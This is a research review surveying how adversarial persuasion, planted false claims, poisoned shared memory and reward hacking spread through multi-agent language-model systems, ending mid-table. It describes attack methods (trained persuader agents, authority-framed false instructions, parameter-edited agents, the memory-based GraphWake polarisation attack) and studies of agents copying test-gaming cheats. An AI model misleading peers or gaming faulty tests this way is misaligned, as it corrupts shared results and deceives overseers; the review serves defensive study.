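Trained persuasion carries over to new settings, but with limits. The persuader from Bozdag and colleagues was trained on a different subject area and against one listener at a time, yet it lowered the score of a group of three by 26 points. The adversary that Ju and colleagues trained did as much harm on four question sets that were not in its training as on MMLU-Pro. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that another trained persuader also worked on models that were not used in its training. In a separate game, however, Ju and colleagues' adversary had no effect on Gemma-3-12B, although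 it was the most effective of those tested against four of six models.

### Preventing a decision

The adversary in that game doesn't need to persuade anyone of a particular answer. Three honest agents and one adversary start at random points on a line from 0 to 20, and each announces a new position every round. The honest agents succeed if all three stand at the same point within ten rounds. They succeeded in 46% of games when nobody interfered and in 14% against the trained adversary. An adversary that followed a fixed rule instead of learning, always announcing the end of the line farthest from the honest agents, cut the rate to 24%.

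A debate that requires unanimity has a similar weakness, since an adversary can prevent a decision by never changing its answer. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* pairs a team leader with a misleading adviser, and counts discussions that end without a decision separately from those in which the leader rejects or accepts the wrong solution. Accuracy alone would not show whether a group chose the wrong answer or failed to reach one.

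### One liar among five advisers

In many systems a single agent collects opinions and then decides alone. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent five peers' answers with short rationales and varied how many of the five were adversaries. The table shows how often the deciding agent was right. The ambiguous questions come from a test of social stereotypes. Their text does not give the answer, so the correct reply is that nobody can tell.

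| Adversaries among five peers | Gemma 3 12B, social science exams | GPT-4o, social science exams | GPT-4o, ambiguous questions | o4-mini, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 75.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 61.5% | 75.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 57.0% | 73.5% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 36.0% | 66.0% | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 54.5% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 41.5% | 23.7% | 27.8% |

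A lone adversary had almost no effect here. Across all the exam subjects and all six models in the main experiment, it lowered the deciding agent's score by at most 3 points. Scores collapsed when adversaries formed a majority, including for o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers.

The design of Ko and colleagues' experiment explains much of this pattern. The peers never read one another's answers, so a single adversary cannot persuade the other four. In a debate it can, and each peer it persuades repeats the wrong answer to the deciding agent as if it were a separate opinion. An adversary that persuaded two honest peers would, in effect, move the deciding agent from the second row of the table to the fourth. This is an extrapolation, but it would explain why one adversary can have a much larger effect in Ju and colleagues' debates than in Ko and colleagues' experiment.

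The steep fall is also partly due to the prompt, which instructed the deciding agent to choose an answer based on the other agents' responses and not to explain its choice. All the adversaries backed the same wrong option, so a model that agreed with five unanimous agents was partly following its instructions.

### Ability, length and style

Ko and colleagues then used a stronger model to write the adversaries' wrong rationales. They treated the quality of the writing as a sign of expertise and didn't label any peer as an expert. When GPT-4o replaced Qwen2.5-7B as the single adversary, a Qwen2.5-7B deciding agent lost another 4 points on the stereotype questions and 1 on the exams. A larger deciding agent, Qwen2.5-14B, lost 1.5 points and less than half a point, respectively. The effect was larger with three adversaries, and larger still on some other tasks. A stronger Qwen model often misled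 the Qwen agents more than GPT-4o did, which fits the earlier finding that models are most easily misled into mistakes they are already inclined to make.

A lone adversary had more influence when it wrote a longer rationale. Lengthening the rationale from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the stereotype questions by 3 to 4 points. It lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by about 10 points on the versions where the text settles the answer, but by almost nothing on the ambiguous ones.

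Rhetorical style had a less consistent effect. Ko and colleagues told groups of three adversaries to stress their credentials, to present evidence and logic, or to appeal to emotion. None of these styles reliably harmed Qwen2.5-7B more than a neutral rationale did. On the exams, stressing credentials and presenting evidence and logic both made Qwen2.5-14B less accurate. On the stereotype questions, all three styles lowered its score by up to 7 points when the text was ambiguous, but not when it was clear.

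### Reasoning models as persuaders and as targets

Many recent models write a long private chain of reasoning before they answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested whether this reasoning makes a model more persuasive and harder to persuade in *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025). They paired seven models, some of which can run with or without this reasoning, and had one model in each pair argue for a wrong answer to an MMLU question that the other had answered correctly.

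Reasoning privately before writing the message did not reliably help the persuader. It changed the rate of harmful adoption by −9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2 for Qwen3-32B and +2 for Hunyuan-7B. Showing the reasoning to the listener raised the rate by 21 points on average. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with other text to find out why.

| Text added to the persuader's message | Harmful adoption |
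|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Most of the advantage therefore came from the amount of text rather than the argument in it. The content still had some effect, because reasoning that didn't match the message made it less persuasive than no reasoning at all. Not all models respond to length this way. Empty reasoning made one model in Hao and colleagues' experiment harder to persuade.

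Target models resisted persuasion better with reasoning switched on. Harmful adoption fell by 3 points when the persuader kept its reasoning private and by 10 when the persuader showed it. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step gave a smaller benefit. Weaker models were generally easier to persuade, but the persuader's ability made little difference, perhaps because the questions were simple. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one option D. Swapping their positions changed the rates but not the pattern across models.

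Reasoning before answering therefore offers modest protection against a single persuader. The o4-mini results from Ko and colleagues show that little of that protection may remain once several peers agree on the wrong answer.

### Judges misled by confident falsehoods

Some systems have a judge read two conflicting answers and pick one. Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested this setup in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, using TruthfulQA questions and five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In each test, one copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally and a second defended a false one as forcefully as it could, with neither able to reply to the other. A third copy then decided which answer was right.

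The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. It treats a hesitant mistake and a confident one alike, so Agarwal and Khanna also weight each decision by the judge's confidence:

CW-POR = Σ_i (e_i · c_i) / Σ_i c_i.

For question i, e_i is 1 if the judge picked the false answer and 0 if it picked the true one, and c_i is the judge's confidence. c_i equals the judge's own rating from 1 to 5, divided by 5, times the probability that the model assigns to the answer it prefers. For example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

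Suppose a judge is wrong on one question in four, an override rate of 25%. If its confidence is 0.9 on the mistake and 0.3 on each correct decision, the confidence-weighted override rate is 0.9 / 1.8 = 50%. If its confidence is 0.3 on the mistake and 0.9 on each correct decision, the weighted rate is 0.3 / 3.0 = 10%. A system that passes on only the judge's confident verdicts would be dangerous in the first case and fairly safe in the second.

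Most of the judges had their lowest weighted rate when both answers were limited to 90 to 120 words, and did worse with very short answers. With longer answers, the results varied by model. Mistral 7B became easier to mislead again, while Phi-4 14B stayed relatively hard to mislead but remained quite confident when it was wrong. Longer arguments did not consistently help the false side here, perhaps because the true side's length limit rose too.

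Most models also had higher rates on TruthfulQA's ordinary questions than on those written to trick a model. But only the false side was allowed to be persuasive, so the results compare a forceful lie with a neutral explanation. They don't show what happens when the truth is argued just as forcefully.

### When persuasion helps the truth

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied that case in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. More persuasive debaters can lead to more truthful answers, as *Debate to Deceive* (2026) summarises the result. This seems to contradict the experiments above, in which better persuasion made groups less accurate.

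The results are compatible because Khan and colleagues made both sides more persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* states the premise of this kind of debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, extra skill helps the truthful side more.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the judge's log-odds in favour of the true answer are the strength of the true case minus the strength of the false one, and each side's skill multiplies the strength of its case. If the true case has strength 3 and the false one 2, the log-odds are 1 and the judge is right 73% of the time. Doubling both sides' skill gives 6 − 4 = 2, and the judge is right 88% of the time. Doubling only the liar's skill gives 3 − 4 = −1, and the judge is right 27% of the time. If the two cases were equally strong, multiplying both sides' skill equally would change nothing.

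Putting one adversary among cooperative peers resembles a debate in which only the liar's skill improves. No agent is assigned to refute the adversary, and if the honest agents are unsure of the answer, perhaps none of them argues for the right one. The honest agents also both argue and judge, so each one the adversary persuades then argues for the wrong answer too. They have less reason to discount what they read than a judge who knows that two rivals are each trying to win, because their prompt usually presents the other responses as advice. Over many questions, a group could learn that one member is persistently wrong and treat that member's support for an answer as evidence against it, but in a single debate the group has no such record.

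Tests of opposed debate have had mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training made models less prone to exploit flaws in an AI grader's feedback. It also cites two earlier studies in which one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, and another in which debate helped people supervise unreliable experts. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* finds that, on subjective questions with no answer key, models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. This gives honest debaters some advantage, but only if the position they already hold is right.

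Few studies compare the two arrangements directly. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research on persuading models has typically involved one persuader and one listener, without an opposing advocate. In the van debate, Agent C could point out that the van spends twice as long at the lower speed, but the protocol only requires it to reconsider its own answer in light of the others. An opposing advocate would have to find the error in Agent A's third step and keep arguing the point until the judge decided.

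## How false claims spread through agent networks and shared memory

In a debate, a false claim affects one group answering one question. In larger systems, an agent's output often becomes input for other agents that never saw the discussion, and it may stay in a shared file or database long after the discussion ends. The claim can then reach agents that nobody tried to persuade, usually without the argument they would need to check it.

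### How a claim loses its origin

Suppose the three agents were working out the van's average speed for a delivery company and settled on 45 km/h. A scheduling agent uses that figure to allow eight hours for three round trips totalling 360 kilometres, which really take nine. Another agent writes "average speed on this route: 45 km/h" to a shared memory without recording who calculated it or how. A week later, another agent retrieves the entry and repeats it in a report on fuel costs.

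When a fourth agent wants to check the speed, it finds the memory entry, the fuel report and the schedule, which implies the same figure because 360 divided by 8 is 45. These look like three independent sources, but all of them depend on Agent A's faulty reasoning. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern, in which agents store early errors as assumptions and later find them again as apparent corroboration.

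*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) calls it "provenance collapse" when nobody can trace a retrieved memory to its writer, source or date. Designers could prevent much of this by storing those details with each entry, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such record-keeping for agent memory as underdeveloped.

Screening claims before they enter shared memory doesn't keep out every false one. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that checks based on source agreement, consistency and source authority each let some falsehoods into the memory and then into a later agent's answer. Whether a claim got in depended more on the form of its second source than on whether the claim was true.

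### Counting one report five times

The fourth agent's mistake is double counting, and a short calculation shows how much it can matter. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and a source that is right 60% of the time says it is true. The source would say this with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.4 if it were false, so its report multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Even odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60.

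If five agents repeat that report and the reader treats them as five independent sources, the reader multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times:

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, and 7.6 / (7.6 + 1) ≈ 0.88.

Five independent reports would have justified a probability of 0.88, but the copies add no evidence, so the correct probability is still 0.60. A reader who acts on 0.88 expects to be wrong in about one of every eight such cases but is actually wrong in two of every five. With ten copies, the mistaken probability rises to 0.98.

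*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) distinguishes the number of reports from the number of "evidence roots" they descend from. Confusing the two produced large errors in confidence in its simulations, although the simulated agents followed a formula and may not behave like real ones. People make a similar mistake, known as correlation neglect. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites studies of this mistake as a reason to instruct models to count each source once.

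Language models respond to copied reports, but in different ways. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models with false claims about invented people, which the models could not check from memory, and let them answer true, false or unsure. Phi-4, a small open-weight model, called the claims true 33% of the time after one news report and 96% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 11% of the time after one report, 59% after three identical ones and 100% after three with different wording. When told in a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro took this into account, but the two locally run models in the test ignored it.

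Kawada and Kellis found that most of the models they tested discounted exact repetitions much more heavily than a simple sum of separate messages would predict. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of repetition that Schuster and colleagues measured, but the two studies used different models and materials, which may explain the difference. Gemini's answers suggest that wording matters too. A model may recognise a word-for-word copy but mistake a paraphrase for a second source. Agents constantly paraphrase one another's work when they summarise it, so the ordinary work of a network may make copies harder to recognise.

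### A model of the cascade

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapt a standard model of epidemics to follow one false claim through a network. Each agent i has an adoption probability, s_i(t), which is the chance that its output in round t asserts the claim or relies on it. Quoting the claim in order to reject it doesn't count. The error coverage, S(t), is the average of these probabilities over all n agents:

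S(t) = (1/n) Σ_i s_i(t).

The group has reached false consensus when S(t) rises above a threshold τ and stays there for a set number of rounds. Xie and colleagues specify only that τ is between 0 and 1, so false consensus can mean a lasting majority or near-unanimity, depending on the value chosen. Wrong unanimity means a coverage of 1.

From one round to the next, the adoption probability changes as follows:

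s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π_j (1 − β · s_j(t))].

The first term covers agents that had already adopted the claim, and δ is the share of them that drop it each round. The second covers agents that had not. The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads, and β is the chance that one adopter's message persuades a reader. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads one adopter has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in that round, and an agent that reads four has an 84% chance (1 − 0.63⁴). In the model, four adopters therefore count as four independent chances of adoption, even if all four got the claim from the same source.

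Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for a small error to grow at first:

β · ρ(A) > δ.

Here A is the table of which agents read which, and ρ(A), its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four others, and 0 for a one-way chain, where no message returns to an earlier agent. The condition therefore implies that an error can't grow in a chain, yet an error reached 92% of the agents in the chain that Xie and colleagues tested. If each agent passes an error on once, it can travel the length of a chain without feedback. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

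The model's fit to data is also weaker support than it appears. To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless code word in groups of five agents and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. The model's curves matched the data closely, but each curve had two adjustable parameters and only a few data points to fit. A code word is also neither true nor false, so these tests measured copying, not persuasion. A separate fit to records of planted false instructions was less close.

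### Chains, stars and meshes

For the main measurements, Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about where a project's data was stored in one agent's instructions, then counted how many agents ended up relying on it. They tested six common software frameworks for building teams of agents. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, a central agent called the hub assigns tasks and collects the results. In a mesh, all agents read a shared conversation.

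| Framework | Network | Agents | Final coverage | How the error spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% | One agent at a time |
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89% | One agent at a time |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% | In a jump, once the hub adopted it |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% | In a jump, once the hub adopted it |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% | To everyone within three steps |
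| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% | To everyone within three steps |

The error reached nearly every agent in all six systems, so the shape of the network mostly affected how fast it spread. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the error. However, the teams were very small, and the first agent received the error in its own instructions, which models are trained to follow.

Xie and colleagues found that false claims spread much more when they appeared to come from an authority. A bare false claim inserted into the conversation reached the final product close to 0% of the time in most settings, although one combination of framework and task reached 47%. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it reached the final product 85 to 100% of the time in five of the frameworks and 32 to 52% of the time in CrewAI. CrewAI and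 LangGraph both connect their agents in a star, so differences in how the software routes and reuses messages can matter as much as the shape of the network. Xie and colleagues don't name the language model behind the agents, which makes these rates hard to apply to other systems. They propose a defence that traces each claim to its source.

In the star networks, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error that started at the hub reached every agent in both frameworks. One that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI, because it could spread further only if the hub accepted it. A hub can therefore stop workers' errors from spreading, but the network has no check on the hub's own errors.

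Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as later work builds on them. This is plausible, as the van schedule suggests, but they didn't measure how hard errors were to reverse. They counted the rounds of contaminated work produced before a correction, which rose from 1.0 to 3.9 when the correction came at step 6 instead of step 2. A later correction almost always follows more contaminated work, even if it is no harder to make.

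Other experiments also found that claims spread less when they have to pass through an intermediary. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents a belief or goal, such as devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI, and told it to spread the idea. They counted another agent as converted only if it advocated the idea in its own memory file. The ideas spread far less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass them to the rest. Part of this difference may come from the design, because the researchers had refined the messages by trial and error in a network where the first agent could contact everyone.

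Harmful ideas spread less readily than benign ones, and some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, never adopted the idea of AI supremacy. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

### False claims that outlast the conversation

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on memory in which the attacker could alter one agent before it joined a group chat but could not write the agents' prompts. The researchers first trained that agent to back up its answers with detailed evidence, real or invented. They then edited its parameters to change a single fact, for instance so that it said the baseball player Kenny Lofton played football. The agent had no instruction to deceive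 anyone, so it spread the false fact much as a sincerely mistaken agent would.

Five agents discussed the fact for three rounds. The researchers then stored the chat in a database with chats about other facts and asked an unaltered agent the question again. The conversation was no longer in the agent's context, but its software retrieved the stored messages that looked most relevant. The table shows how often unaltered agents gave the false answer on one of the two sets of facts.

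| | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with no chat | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| At the end of the chat | 42.3% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Later, with one retrieved message | 27.0% | 40.4% | 38.5% |
| Later, with ten retrieved messages | 40.5% | 40.4% | 50.7% |

The false fact was therefore about as influential after retrieval as in the chat itself. For two of the models, retrieving ten messages instead of one raised the error rate by 12 to 14 points. The extra messages may have looked like corroboration, although most of those on the topic would have come from the same chat. The first message retrieved may also have sometimes lacked a clear answer that one of the others supplied.

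The altered agent had somewhat less influence in larger groups. With Vicuna, unaltered agents gave the false answer 46% of the time in groups of two, 42% in groups of five and 29% in groups of ten. All three models are small and several generations old, so the result mainly shows that ordinary retrieval can carry a falsehood from one conversation into another. Another version of the paper reports that prompting agents to verify what they share and having supervisory agents watch the chat both reduced the spread.

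More recent models that have been misled can also pass the error to the next agent. In *Lying with Truths* (2026), groups of colluding agents misled models from 14 families about rumours based on real events. More than 60% of the time, the agents that later judged the matter accepted the resulting false beliefs.

### Direct and relayed persuasion

An agent that hears a claim second-hand may also have heard it from the original source, so an experiment has to separate the two routes. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) does this in a simulated social network. The study covers four models, 55 policy statements and five networks of 18 to 42 agents, whose connections were copied from who followed whom on Twitter. In half of the 4,400 runs, one agent argued for the statement. In the other half, a second agent argued against it. The remaining agents could post, comment,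 repost or do nothing for ten rounds.

After each round, the software prompted every agent to rate its position on a seven-point scale and used the probabilities of the seven answers to calculate a score from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). It also logged whether each message came directly from a persuader or through another agent that shared the persuader's view at the time. The table shows the change in an agent's score associated with one more message of each kind, in the runs with two persuaders.

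| Message | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, direct | +0.55 | +0.42 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| In favour, relayed | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Against, direct | −0.69 | −0.55 | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| Against, relayed | −0.17 | −0.22 | −0.04 | −0.53 |

Direct messages were much more strongly associated with shifts in agents' views than relayed messages were. Over a whole run, an agent received about 50 direct messages from each side. Those in favour of the statement corresponded to a total shift of 16 to 26 points towards it, and those against it to a shift of 22 to 32 points away. Relayed messages against the statement corresponded to a shift of 1.5 to 5.3 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, a relayed message against the statement was associated with as large a shift as a direct one, and the total shift was smaller only because fewer relayed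 messages arrived. An auditor who watched only the two persuaders would miss the influence of relayed messages.

These associations don't establish that the messages caused the shifts. The researchers set each agent's starting opinion by its place in the network, which also determined what it read. In the runs with a single persuader, the number of messages an agent received hardly predicted its change in opinion, although in the sparser networks 69 to 83% of agents moved at least 10 points towards the persuader. Policy statements can't be marked right or wrong, so the study measures the spread of opinions rather than errors.

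More connections did not always help a persuader. In the densest network, only 22 to 52% of agents moved towards a single persuader, well below the rate in the sparser networks. With two persuaders, the one arguing in favour won over more agents in the dense network (49 to 68%) than in the others (37 to 55%). Only one of the five networks was dense, so another feature of that network could explain both results.

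The agents' posts showed little of this movement. Agents announced a reversal of opinion in only 0.2% of posts and a softening in 12%, so an agent could change its position and start passing on the new one without saying that it had changed.

### When conduct spreads instead of belief

The largest recent experiment on contagion among agents concerns conduct rather than false beliefs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Some agents cheated by writing code that returned whatever answer the faulty test expected. Another agent can copy such code without believing anything false, because it may know that the test is wrong, and the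 code does pass it.

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without the note. The record gave agents both a sign that cheating was permitted and a working method, which they could still use after the audit withdrew the permission.

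To study network shape, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Imitation doesn't explain all of this cheating, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated when the only teammates they saw were six honest ones that failed the test.

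Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours. A difference in this direction is plausible because random links carry a claim or habit to new parts of the network, while in a clustered network it tends to circulate among the same few agents. Vaid notes that the experiment had little statistical power to detect such a difference.

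The timing of a warning mattered more. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat carried no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. Models also responded differently to seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases, while GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%.

Cheating spread less through written notes than within a conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that of the comparison group. False facts persisted much better in storage in the older experiment by Ju, Wang and colleagues, but that database kept the agents' original messages, including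 the false answer and its invented evidence.

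## When discussion polarises a group and when it produces uniform opinion

In most of the groups described so far, the agents' opinions became more alike as they talked, whether they settled on a right answer or a wrong one. Discussion can also drive agents' opinions further apart, particularly on questions of value or policy, where there is no established correct answer to converge on.

Agents polarise when their beliefs move further apart, so they can disagree without polarising. Two agents that give a claim probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 have polarised if discussion moves them to 0.95 and 0.10, but not if they keep their original figures. In shared extremity, agents move towards the same extreme, as when agents that start at 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 all end above 0.90. Psychologists often call this "group polarization", as O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) note in *Scientific Polarization*, even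 though the group may end up more united than before. Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian simulation model of group deliberation and polarization*, reproduced it with simulated agents, which became more extreme in the direction they already leaned and came to trust one another more.

### One report, opposite conclusions

Agents can polarise on identical evidence if they trust its source differently. Suppose two agents give a claim even odds, and a source then reports that the claim is true. If an agent thinks the source is right with probability r, each independent report multiplies that agent's odds on the claim by r / (1 − r).

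| | Agent X (r = 0.8) | Agent Y (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one report | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| After two reports | 0.94 | 0.16 |

Agent X's odds rise to 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1, while Agent Y's fall to 3 to 7 and then 9 to 49. The agents started in complete agreement, read the same two reports and ended almost 80 percentage points apart.

Agent Y's figure of 30% is a strong assumption because it means the source is wrong more often than a coin toss. That might be reasonable for a suspected liar, but a careless source would be right closer to 50% of the time, and Agent Y would then ignore its reports and stay at even odds.

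With mixed evidence, the agents can move in opposite directions even if both trust every source to some extent. Suppose both start at even odds, and one source says the claim is true while another says it is false. Agent X thinks the first source is right 80% of the time and the second 60%, and Agent Y thinks the reverse. Agent X's odds become 4 × (0.4 / 0.6) = 2.67, a probability of 0.73. Agent Y's become 1.5 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.375, a probability of 0.27.

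Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, studied pairs of people who start with opposing beliefs and each become more confident in their own after seeing the same data. They found that some cases are consistent with correct probabilistic reasoning, so polarisation alone does not prove that an agent has reasoned badly.

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst points out a limit to this defence. Under the standard Bayesian assumptions, an agent's present opinion must equal its estimate of its future rational opinion. Before the first report, Agent X thinks the source equally likely to say "true" or "false", so it expects to end at 0.80 or 0.20, which average to its present 0.50. It can foresee a disagreement with Agent Y, but not which side it will be on. People can often predict which way their opinions will shift, and under the standard assumptions, differences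 in trust can't make that rational. Dorst rejects those assumptions and argues that predictable polarisation can be rational.

### When agents trust those who agree with them

Agents X and Y had fixed levels of trust. O'Connor and Weatherall made trust depend on agreement, in a simulation of 2 to 20 scientists who choose between an established treatment that works half the time and a new one that is in fact better. Each scientist tests whichever treatment looks better to it and shares the results with all the others. Nobody lies or hides data, but each scientist doubts the results of colleagues who hold different beliefs. When a colleague reports a result E, the reader's probability that E really occurred is

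1 − min(1, d · m) · (1 − P(E)).

Here P(E) is the probability the reader gave the result before the report, d is the gap between the two scientists' beliefs, and m sets how quickly trust falls as the gap grows. If the two agree, the reader accepts the result fully. Once d · m reaches 1, the report leaves the reader's probability at P(E). With m = 2, this happens at a gap of 0.5.

In one of their illustrations, two scientists give the new treatment probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 of being better. The first scientist's test of it succeeds, and their probabilities rise to 0.88 and 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the sceptic will discount the next result more heavily. If this continues, the sceptic may start ignoring the other scientist's results before being persuaded by them.

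When the scientists trusted all results equally, every run ended in consensus, usually on the better treatment. When they discounted colleagues who disagreed, 50% of runs ended in a stable division, 40% in a correct consensus and 10% in a false one. O'Connor and Weatherall count a single permanent dissenter as a division, and they warn that these percentages depend heavily on the model's settings. Stronger mistrust also left more scientists believing that the worse treatment was better. In a second version of the model, scientists who disagreed strongly enough with a colleague treated that colleague's data as evidence for the opposite conclusion, as Agent Y does.

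Mistrust of this kind can also link unrelated opinions. Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which people who judge information by its source quickly split into two camps that disagree on almost everything, including logically unrelated topics.

Language-model agents also give some sources more weight than others, which is part of what causes such a split. But copies of one model with the same prompt will usually give the most weight to the same sources, so they would need different instructions, memories or information about one another to polarise in this way. This fits an experiment by Chuang and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Agent-based Modeling* (2026). Networks of language-model agents drifted towards consensus unless the experimenters gave the agents a confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed.

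### Grouping by similar opinion

Agents that choose whom to read can end up divided even if they trust everyone they read. O'Connor and Weatherall describe an older model by Hegselmann and Krause in which each agent repeatedly averages its opinion with those of all agents within a certain distance. Suppose six agents hold the opinions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If each averages with everyone, all six arrive at 0.5. If each averages only with agents within 0.25 of its own opinion, three settle at 0.2 and three at 0.8, too far apart to influence each other.

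The camps in this example are no further apart than before, and the variance of the opinions falls slightly, from 0.097 to 0.090. The variety within each camp has disappeared, but the disagreement between camps remains. This would look like mild convergence by a single measure of spread.

Sociologists use the word homophily for the tendency of similar individuals to connect. *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes status homophily, based on social characteristics, from value homophily, based on shared beliefs and attitudes. Value homophily affects polarisation most directly because it determines which opinions an agent reads.

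The best-measured case is Chirper, a social network whose users are language-model agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that the text of posts by members of the same community was 1.22 times as similar as that of posts by two random agents. Agents might grow alike after following each other, so the study also looked at the point when each connection formed, and found that agents were already 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents.

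That result concerns similar posts, which don't necessarily express similar opinions. Two agents that argue opposite sides of the same policy may write very similar posts, and two that agree about it may usually post about different things. The Chirper data show that agents seek out others who write about similar things, which may or may not separate opposing views. Piao and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. According to *Agent-based Modeling*, they observed polarisation in networks that thousands of language-model agents had formed themselves.

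### Dividing a community with different arguments

In *GraphWake* (2026), Bu, Chen and colleagues tested whether an outsider could polarise a community without controlling the agents' instructions or choosing whom they read. Attempts to spread one claim to everyone, described in the previous section, tend to make agents more alike. In the *GraphWake* attack, the outsider instead shows a few agents on each side arguments that reinforce their existing position. The agents' memory systems store these arguments, and the agents repeat them in public discussion, where others pick them up.

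Bu and colleagues ran the attack only in simulation. They rebuilt eight discussions from Moltbook, a Reddit-like platform for agents, about consciousness and emergence. Each discussion had 30 to 50 agents and ran for five rounds. The agents used Qwen3.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash with one of three memory systems. Every agent saw roughly equal numbers of posts from each side, so one-sided reading can't explain the result. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored how strongly each agent supported or opposed each position on a scale from −1 to 1.

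The first of their two measures is the variance of these scores. The second, adapted from an index by the economists Esteban and Ray, measures the division between a supporting and an opposing camp:

ER = π₊ · π₋ · (π₊ + π₋) · |μ₊ − μ₋|,

where π₊ and π₋ are the two camps' shares of the population and μ₊ and μ₋ are their average scores. If half of the agents average +0.6 and half average −0.6, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1.2 = 0.30. If the split is 90% to 10% with the same averages, it is 0.11. A unanimous group scores 0 however extreme it is, so the index doesn't mistake shared extremity for division.

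| Measure | Ordinary discussion | 10% of agents targeted |
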